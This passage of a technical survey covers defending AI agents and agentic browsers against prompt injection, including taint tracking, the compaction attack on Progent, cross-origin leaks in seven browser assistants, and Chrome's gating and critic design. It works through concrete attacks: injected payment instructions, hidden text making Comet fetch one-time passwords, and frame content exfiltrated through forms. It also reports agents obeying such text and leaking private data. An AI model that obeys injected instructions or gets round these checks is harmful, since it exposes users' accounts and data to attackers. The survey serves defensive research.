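NeuroTaint first looks for content with the check that needs the least computation. It adds a unique code to the source's text and searches for that code in what the agent sent or wrote. If the code is missing, it measures the longest sequence of text that the source and the sink share. It then compares their meanings, using a small model that turns each text into a list of numbers. Finally, it repeats that comparison passage by passage, because one injected paragraph has little effect on the overall meaning of a long page.

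If none of these checks finds anything, NeuroTaint tests whether the source influenced the agent's decision. It replaces the source's text with something neutral, such as a message that the search found nothing, and uses a model to judge whether the agent would still have made the same call. If not, NeuroTaint concludes that the source influenced the decision. The model also outputs a confidence score, but this is not a measured probability.

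NeuroTaint tracks data across sessions by saving the taint label with each note in the agent's memory and restoring it when the agent retrieves the note. In one test, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast on Monday and includes it in a report on Thursday. The restored label connects the two sessions, and NeuroTaint then applies the same checks for content and influence.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Text from the source reaches or influences the sink in half of the scenarios.

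| Scenarios | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content reaches the sink in the same session | 130 | 122 | 86 |
| Source influences a decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Reuse across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| No flow | 200 | 16 | 106 |

The usual summary of such results is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real flows the detector finds). It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES 0.522.

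This comparison is not a fair test of FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built to prevent harmful actions. A path from a web page to an email is a good reason to flag the email, even if it contains nothing from the page, but TaintBench counts that flag as a false alarm. A detector that flagged every scenario would have scored 0.667, well above FIDES. FIDES flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 missed flows and may reflect how the researchers connected it.

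The researchers also built the benchmark themselves. NeuroTaint and FIDES scored almost the same on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two existing benchmarks that measure unsafe actions. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets for tracing what agents do and found none that tests the complete chain of provenance, so no neutral test was readily available.

NeuroTaint performed worst when two texts were similar but unconnected. TaintBench includes 14 scenarios in which the agent writes about the same topic as the source without using it, and NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14. A browser's taint marks avoid this error because they follow the copying itself, regardless of topic. NeuroTaint, like the XSS Auditor, infers a flow by comparing what went in with what came out.

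NeuroTaint audits a run after it ends, taking a quarter of a second on average per unit of the run. That delay might also be acceptable during a run, but the runtime would then have to hold each action until the check finished.

### When the runtime shortens the conversation

When a conversation grows too long, the runtime replaces the older part with a model-written summary, a step called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects systems that use only the user's request to decide what an agent may do. One of them, Progent, turns the request into a list of permitted tools and limits on how the agent may use them.

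Progent relies on the user's message containing only the user's words. But when Claude Code compacts a conversation, or Codex compacts one locally, it inserts the summary as a user message. This happened in all 1,108 automatic compactions the researchers recorded.

In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. One of the transactions contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent then treats this as a user request and permits a transfer to the attacker's account.

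The attack also works without an instruction. In another test, the user had given the landlord's account number, and a notice from the attacker stated a different number as plain information. When the user later asked the agent to pay the rent, the policy based on a leading model's summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, or 59% when a different model wrote the policy. Policies based on the user's own words never allowed payment to that account.

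Progent normally generates its policy once, at the start of a session, but the researchers had it generate a new one for each request. The agent completed 12% of later tasks with a single policy and 68% when the policy could change, so a useful agent needs some way to update its permissions.

A better summary would solve only part of the problem. The models that wrote the summaries usually marked injected instructions as suspicious, but they rarely marked the false account number, because it looked like any other record. Fei and colleagues prove that this limit applies to every system that judges text without knowing who wrote it. Let *p*_L be the probability that such a system accepts an account number from a legitimate record, and *p*_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's forgery. Then

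*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A),

where *P*_L and *P*_A describe the texts the system might receive in the two cases, and TV (total variation distance) measures how distinguishable they are, from 0 to 1. If the attacker imitates the format perfectly, the distance is 0, and the system must accept forgeries exactly as often as genuine records.

Their solution gives the agent and Progent different inputs. The runtime attaches a cryptographic code that an attacker cannot forge to each user message when it arrives. At compaction, the runtime copies these messages word for word and records their order. The agent continues from the summary, but Progent receives only the user's messages. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, Progent permits nothing. Without the check for missing messages, an attacker could suppress a later message in which the user canceled a payment.

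With this fix, no attacker's action succeeded in 40 AgentDojo runs under attack, and the fix also withstood eight attacks designed to defeat it. It can't help if the user says "pay the bill in this file", because the account number then comes from the file. To cover that case, the runtime would need some way to confirm who wrote the file.

Text can lose its label in a similar way when one agent delegates work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An instruction hidden in the applicant database had no effect on the first two agents. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the data to the attacker. The researchers fixed this by sending untrusted values separately from the request. Developers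 adding taint tracking to Chromium had to solve a similar problem where text passed between the JavaScript engine and the part of the browser that displays pages.

### How the problems compare with those in the browser

Overtainting does more damage in an agent than in a browser. Stock and colleagues' taint-tracking filter interfered with only 1.8% of sites because it could check whether marked text had become code and let it through if it had not. An agent reading English cannot make that check. The yes-or-no answers in FIDES are the closest equivalent, since they leave no room for a command.

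Undertainting occurs in agents for some of the same reasons as in browsers. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can lose a label when a program skips a step. Suppose a program sets a variable called `rich` to true, then changes it to false if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never happens, so CaMeL leaves the variable unmarked even though its value reveals that the balance is high. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s, and Vogt and colleagues' 2007 browser guarded against it. CaMeL reduces the danger by having a model that has read only trusted text write the program, since that model is unlikely to write code that exploits this flaw.

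CaMeL's planning model can still write a dangerous program by accident. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. In Garby and colleagues' tests without policies, the model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction the file might contain, which let the attacker choose among tools.

FIDES deliberately does not track what an observer could learn from the order in which the agent uses its tools, since blocking this would rule out too many tasks. Garby and colleagues took a stricter approach. They designed a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that labels follow data through every program. The proof does not cover what an attacker might learn from whether a program finishes.

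Taint labels need to persist when an agent stores data. A taint-tracking browser can treat everything in its storage as suspect, and pages will usually still work. An agent that distrusted all its memories would lose much of their benefit, but if it trusted them all, it would accept a poisoned note. NeuroTaint saves the label with the note, which avoids this choice provided that every program that copies the note also copies the label.

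Agents need exceptions, just as browsers did when Stock and colleagues had to make one for JSON messages. Users sometimes want an agent to act on untrusted information, for instance to send a friend $50 using the payment details on the friend's website. Garby and colleagues let the planning model approve such a use in its program, before it has read anything untrusted. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the bill. Without the exception, the agent would have blocked this attack, but it could not have paid a genuine bill either. The agent could instead ask the user to confirm the payment.

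Taint tracking slowed Chromium by 7% to 17% in standard tests, while CaMeL nearly triples the number of tokens used, so their overheads are hard to compare directly. Web users notice small delays on every page, but people who give an agent a task often expect to wait, so the price of the extra tokens may matter more to them than the extra time.

Adding these systems to an agent is easier than adding taint tracking to a browser, which required changes to more than 15,000 lines of Chromium. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL treats the model as a black box, so it can be used with models that a company cannot retrain. But someone has to label the tools, describe their output and write the policies. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one of its two comparisons because that test's generic setup could not accommodate CaMeL's interpreter and tailored policies. Content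 Security Policy had a similar problem on small websites.

### A wrong label at the source

All of these systems depend on the runtime labeling each source correctly, which Garby and colleagues state as a condition of their proof. If the runtime labels a stranger's text as trusted, the rest of the system will carry out the stranger's instructions without breaking any of its rules.

Costa and colleagues labeled a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so their labels covered every place where an attack could appear. Nobody has a list of those places for a real agent. In ten TaintBench scenarios, the attacker's text comes in through a source that is marked as trusted or has no label, and FIDES detected one of the ten.

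A page's web address is easy to mislabel as trusted. By default, FIDES trusts the user's message. If a browser assistant puts the page's address into that message, as in HashJack, any instruction after the # sign also becomes trusted, and the planning model reads it directly. The runtime should label the address separately and treat it as untrusted unless it can confirm that the user typed it.

Tool descriptions present the same risk. CaMeL and FIDES assume the descriptions are trustworthy, which is reasonable when the agent's developer wrote them. With WebMCP, however, a script from an advertising company can supply a description, and the planning model would read it before deciding what to do.

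## What can the agent's runtime enforce when the agent reads and acts?

CaMeL and FIDES track untrusted text through an agent's work. A runtime can also apply simpler controls that don't depend on knowing what influenced the model. It can leave text out of the model's context or refuse an action the model proposes. These controls matter most for an agent with access to email or a bank account, where *Building Browser Agents* (2025) considers even a very low failure rate unacceptable.

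### Why the same-origin policy does not restrain an agent

Since 1995, browsers have had a same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading another site's pages. The browser identifies each page by its origin, the combination of scheme, host name and port in its address. The table compares four addresses with `https://shop.example/shoes`.

| Address | Same origin? |
|---|---|
| `https://shop.example/cart#delivery` | Yes |
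| `http://shop.example/shoes` | No, the scheme differs |
| `https://www.shop.example/shoes` | No, the host name differs |
| `https://shop.example:8443/shoes` | No, the port differs |

Because of this rule, a user can safely keep a bank's site open in one tab and a malicious page in another. But the rule restricts only scripts, so the user can still read an account number in the first tab and type it into the second.

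An agent reads a page, keeps the text in its context, and later clicks and types as the user would, in a browser where the user is already logged in. The browser does not intervene because no script has read another site's page. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a presentation by a Microsoft engineer (Huang, 2025), assumes that agents can inherit the user's identity and read material from several websites. *Building Browser Agents* describes a demonstration by Brave's security team in which a user asked Comet only to summarize a page, and hidden text on the page made it fetch one-time passwords from the user's email.

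### The University of Washington study

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested how seven products handle the boundary between sites. They ran the tests in late January and early February 2026, using web pages they had built about a fictional person named Alice. One page stated that Alice likes cats. Inside it, a frame displayed a second page, which stated that she likes horses. They asked each agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame.

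The researchers used similar pages to test whether the agents could read other tabs, hidden text and passwords, and whether they would type into a form. When an agent did not do as asked, the researchers tried at least three more times in new chats.

| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
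| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | After switching to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

Four products could both read a frame from another site and type into a page, so a successful injection could make them copy data from one site to another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the whole attack only against Atlas in Agent Mode, where an instruction on one page made the agent copy a frame's content into a form that sent it to the attacker. The attack also worked in the other direction, with the frame stealing content from the page around it. This is probably more dangerous, because sites rarely let other sites frame their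 private pages, but many pages contain frames with ads.

The researchers did not find a working injection for Chrome, Claude for Chrome or Comet, but they were not aiming to develop one. All three refused to follow a page's instructions even when the user asked them to. The study therefore shows what an injection could do if it succeeded, but provides little evidence of how often one would succeed.

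Claude for Chrome had the most powerful access because it could run its own JavaScript in any page. In one test, an instruction in a frame led it to change the surrounding page, but only after the user confirmed. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could also read passwords that the screen showed as dots.

The researchers gave all seven vendors more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete injection attack, and the other three had not replied when the paper appeared. A later University of Washington news article reports that Perplexity also declined it. The study rated Microsoft's Edge among the safer products, and gifts from Microsoft partly funded the work. On the study's website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise users to be cautious with all of these features, especially Claude for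 Chrome.

### Data from an earlier page

An agent can leak data between two sites even if it visits them one after the other. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* reports tests in which agents completed a task on a simulated private page, such as a bank or pharmacy account, and then visited a simulated public page containing an injection. Atlas, running on GPT-5.5, wrote the private data into the second page in 99 of 150 runs. Out of 150 runs with each model, Comet did so in 92 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

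These rates are much higher than those the vendors report for their newest models, but the researchers tested older models and wrote each injection to fit the page around it. Without the injections, the agents leaked nothing between the two visits. The results still show that blocking access to frames and other tabs is not enough, because the first page's text remains in the context when the agent reads the second.

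Leaks can also happen without an attacker. The researchers asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarize a page that contained another site's frame and write the summary into a text box on the page. It copied data from the frame in every run. The agent did roughly what the user had asked, but a user could easily overlook the frame.

### Choosing and labeling what the agent reads

The most reliable way to protect a model from a piece of text is to keep that text out of its context, as Claude for Chrome did with URL fragments. In the University of Washington tests, Claude for Chrome and both modes of Atlas read page text that was hidden from the user, while the other products did not.

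Firefox was the strictest. Its assistant received a page's text only when the user clicked a "Summarize page" button. Firefox then wrote a prompt with the text of the main page, left out all frames, and displayed the prompt in the chat, so the user could check exactly what the model had received. However, the assistant could not fill in a form or compare two tabs, which are the kinds of tasks people want agents for.

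A runtime that needs to include more text can label it with the origin of the page it came from. Because the runtime fetched the page, it can identify the origin without relying on the model. SOPGuard, a system from *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, attaches the origin to everything the agent reads and carries the label over to what the agent writes. If the agent is about to write data from one origin into a page from another, SOPGuard stops and asks the user for approval. It reduced the leak rate to zero in the researchers' tests and made the agent 2% to 6% slower. A user can still leak data by approving the wrong request.

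An origin label also doesn't distinguish a site's own text from text that someone else put in its address or on its pages. The fragment, which is the part of an address after the # sign, is not part of the origin, so an instruction in the fragment of a bank's address gets the same label as the bank's own page. A stranger's comment on Reddit gets Reddit's origin. The runtime therefore needs to record more than the origin, including whether the text came from the address, the page or a frame, and whether the user could see it.

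A website can help by labeling a WebMCP tool with `untrustedContentHint`, which warns the agent that the tool's output may contain text written by strangers. According to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, a site can also limit which other sites may use its tools. Both measures depend on the site being honest. Chrome for Developers also recommends rejecting tool responses that are too long, which the runtime can do for any site. Long responses give attackers more room for an injection and can push other information out of the context.

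### How Google designed Chrome's agent

Google has published one of the most detailed designs for controlling a browser agent. Parker described it in December 2025. Suppose a user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe. The full design would work as follows:

1. The planning model proposes a recipe site and a grocery store. A separate gating function, which receives no untrusted web content, checks that both are relevant to the request. It lets the agent read the recipe site, and lets it read, click and type at the store.
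2. The agent opens the recipe. Chrome leaves out frames from origins that are not on the list, such as ads, so the model never reads them.
3. A visitor's comment under the recipe tells AI agents to open the user's email. If the planning model obeys, the gating function rejects the email site as irrelevant.
4. Another comment tells agents to add a gift card to the cart. The store is on the list, so the origin limit does not help. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares the proposed action with the user's request and can veto it.
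5. At the checkout, the agent pauses so that the user can approve the purchase or complete it.

An injected model might also try to leak data by writing it into a web address and opening that address. Chrome therefore restricts addresses written by the model to publicly known ones. It also asks the user before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The model cannot read saved passwords directly.

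The critic receives only a description of each action, never the unfiltered page, so an injection cannot reach it directly. This also leaves it with little information. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill on a page, the critic can confirm that a payment fits the request, but it would have trouble telling whether the account number is genuine. Google's descriptions of the design don't include error rates for the critic.

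Limits on origins can't prevent every leak either. An agent that has read the user's bank balance might choose the cheapest room on a hotel site, and the hotel could then guess that the user is short of money. The agent has copied no text, and the task may require both sites. *AgentTell* (2026) studied six models in 9,760 sessions and found that such choices leaked information without any injection and with the same-origin policy intact.

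### How much of the design Chrome uses

Parker acknowledged that Chrome's first version had a simpler form of origin control, which tracked only the sites where the agent could act and did not yet have a separate list of sites it could only read. This may explain why Gemini could read frames from other sites, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner found about two months later.

In a June 2026 copy of Chromium's published source code, the agent's origin control was on by default, as was the request for permission before opening a sensitive site. The check on whether the agent may move to a new origin was off. According to comments in the code, this check could query Google's server, ask the user, or run in a trial mode that only records the server's response. A screenshot method that blanks out other sites' frames was also off by default. Google can change these settings in the Chrome that people install,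 so the defaults don't prove which checks were running.

*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026), the latest full description, repeats the main parts of the design: the critic, the limits on origins and human approval. Parker had written that the agent "will try to pause" before a consequential action. Berschadski goes further and promises that Chrome requires approval before any high-stakes action, such as finalizing a contract or sending a mass email. Chrome must still recognize that an action is high-stakes, which is harder for an unfamiliar button than for a site on a fixed list.

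Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* that Google has now extended the agent to paying subscribers in India, who must also approve sensitive actions.

### Sandboxes and logged-out browsing

A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, so it limits the damage even if every check on the model fails. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) divides an agentic browser into four zones: the agent's own conversation and local data, the servers that run the model, each website the user visits, and the rest of the internet. Old web attacks become possible again when data moves between these zones without adequate controls.

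The sandboxes in coding agents, such as Claude Code's, mainly protect the user's files and network. A browser agent has to reach websites, so its sandbox must restrict something else, such as access to the user's accounts. OpenAI's Atlas can run its agent logged out, loading the public version of each page without the user's cookies, so an injection can't make the agent read a private account. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had to switch off logged-out mode for their tests, and it stayed off afterward.

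Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from some categories of sensitive sites, including banks. Chromium's default settings stop the agent from opening dangerous types of files and from using the dialog that gives a web page access to files on the computer. These rules are crude, but an injection can't bypass them by persuading the agent. They also block legitimate tasks, such as checking a bank statement.

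### Extensions and infected devices

One objection to relying on the runtime is that it runs on the user's device, where an attacker may be able to tamper with it. The BragJack extension did this by changing the web page that an assistant accepted instructions from.

Vendors can reduce this risk by putting the checks in the browser's core, which ordinary extensions cannot modify. The limits on origins would then apply even if an extension took over the page that sends the orders, provided every order had to pass through the checks. Claude for Chrome is itself an extension, so Anthropic has less control over the browser around it.

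A malicious extension can also do considerable harm without an agent. Search Engine Journal quotes Chrome's warning that extensions with access to a page can already run their own JavaScript there. Companies can block many of these extensions, and Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* for Chrome 147 list new ways to do so by risk score or category.

Google lists a feature that makes it harder for local software to tamper with a company's Chrome policies, but no program can fully protect itself from malicious software that controls the operating system. That malicious software could read the user's files and use their open accounts even if the device had no agent. Only controls outside the device, such as a firewall, would still be reliable.

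### Tired users

Confirmations protect users only if users read them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier studies in which people often missed or ignored security warnings, and note that frequent prompts lead to less secure behavior. An agent with a rule like SOPGuard's would ask for confirmation whenever it copied an ingredient from a recipe site into a store's search box. A user who has approved twenty harmless copies may well approve a harmful one without reading the prompt.

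Users may also turn the questions off. Claude for Chrome's "Act without asking" setting carries the warning "HIGH RISK: Claude can take most actions on the internet now."

The best remedy is to ask the user less often. Chrome's gating function and critic can refuse an irrelevant action without asking the user, which leaves confirmations for rare and serious steps such as payments. Software might also learn which requests a user would approve. Wu, Yang and colleagues studied what influences these decisions and built a model to predict them (*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, 2026). A wrong prediction could grant access that the user would have refused, so this approach suits minor permissions better than payments.

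The runtime should fill in the confirmation prompt with the recipient and amount from the action it is about to carry out, because a model following injected instructions can describe a theft as a routine update. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also suggest that browsers reserve some actions for real users, through a part of the interface that web pages and agents cannot operate. Even with these protections, a user who doesn't know the correct account number can't detect a false one.

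### Every vendor has to get it right

The University of Washington results support the objection that users depend on each vendor's choices. Edge would not read a frame but freely read other tabs, while Comet did the opposite. A user who switches browsers can't assume the same protections apply.

The alternative is for each website to set rules for agents. Roesner and Kohlbrenner discuss ceLLMate, a research system that enforces such rules, but point out that web developers would have to write them correctly. Trusted Types has the same requirement, and few sites have adopted it. A browser update, like the HashJack fixes, needs no work from the sites, and Chrome updates automatically.

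Outsiders can also check the vendors' work. Roesner and Kohlbrenner published their test pages, so anyone can repeat the tests after an update. Google pays up to $20,000 for a demonstrated breach of the security boundaries around Chrome's agent. Common standards would help users more, but they are at an early stage. The WebMCP draft lets a tool request the user's input while it runs, but according to Chrome for Developers, how to manage consent between the parties is still under discussion.

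### What an organization can see

An organization can set some rules in advance. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* help page lists policies that control which sites the agent may act on. Finding out what an agent has done is harder.

When an agent submits data from one site to another, the browser sends a network request, and a proxy that decrypts traffic can read it. Darinor's security blog post *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) therefore partly exaggerates when it argues that moving data this way triggers none of the tools against data loss, which watch network traffic, downloads and the clipboard. But only the runtime, not the proxy, has the information to show whether the employee or the agent entered the data, and which text prompted the agent to do so.

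Chrome already reports some of the information needed to reconstruct an attack. An older Google list of the events that companies can collect from managed browsers includes the web address, the user's name and the action that triggered the event, such as a file upload. Berschadski adds that Chrome's paid business version applies data-loss rules to agents as well as people, and that Chrome's history marks the pages an agent opened in the background. These records could show that an agent had visited a site, but the runtime would have to record more to show that an instruction in a URL fragment had sent it there.

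| What to record | What it would reveal about an attack | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Whether the agent's actions matched it | May mention health, money or a job search |
| The origin, type and time of each text that entered the context | Which page, file, notification or memory came before the action | A detailed history of what the employee read |
| The text itself, or a fingerprint of it | What the hidden instruction was, or whether it also appeared elsewhere | The text may include private emails and the words of people outside the company |
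| Each action, with its destination and content | What the agent sent, and to whom | Copies of messages and form entries |
| The result of each check, and who approved the action | Which control failed | A record of how carefully each employee reads prompts |

A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a text. Identical texts have the same fingerprint, so a security team that stores only fingerprints could still find out that 50 employees' agents had read the same hidden sentence. But a fingerprint can't show what an unknown text contained, and an attacker can change the fingerprint by altering one word. Fingerprints of very short texts also give little privacy, because someone can calculate the fingerprints of likely texts and compare them.

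Storing everything in full would make investigations easier, but it would put the contents of employees' email and open documents in a central database, which would attract attackers. It could also conflict with rules such as CNIL's warning against excessive surveillance of employees.

As a compromise, the device could keep the full record for a few weeks and send the company only origins, actions, check results and fingerprints. Investigators could request the full text after an alarm, but malicious software on the device might delete or change the record first. The fingerprints the company already had would reveal the tampering but could not restore the missing text.
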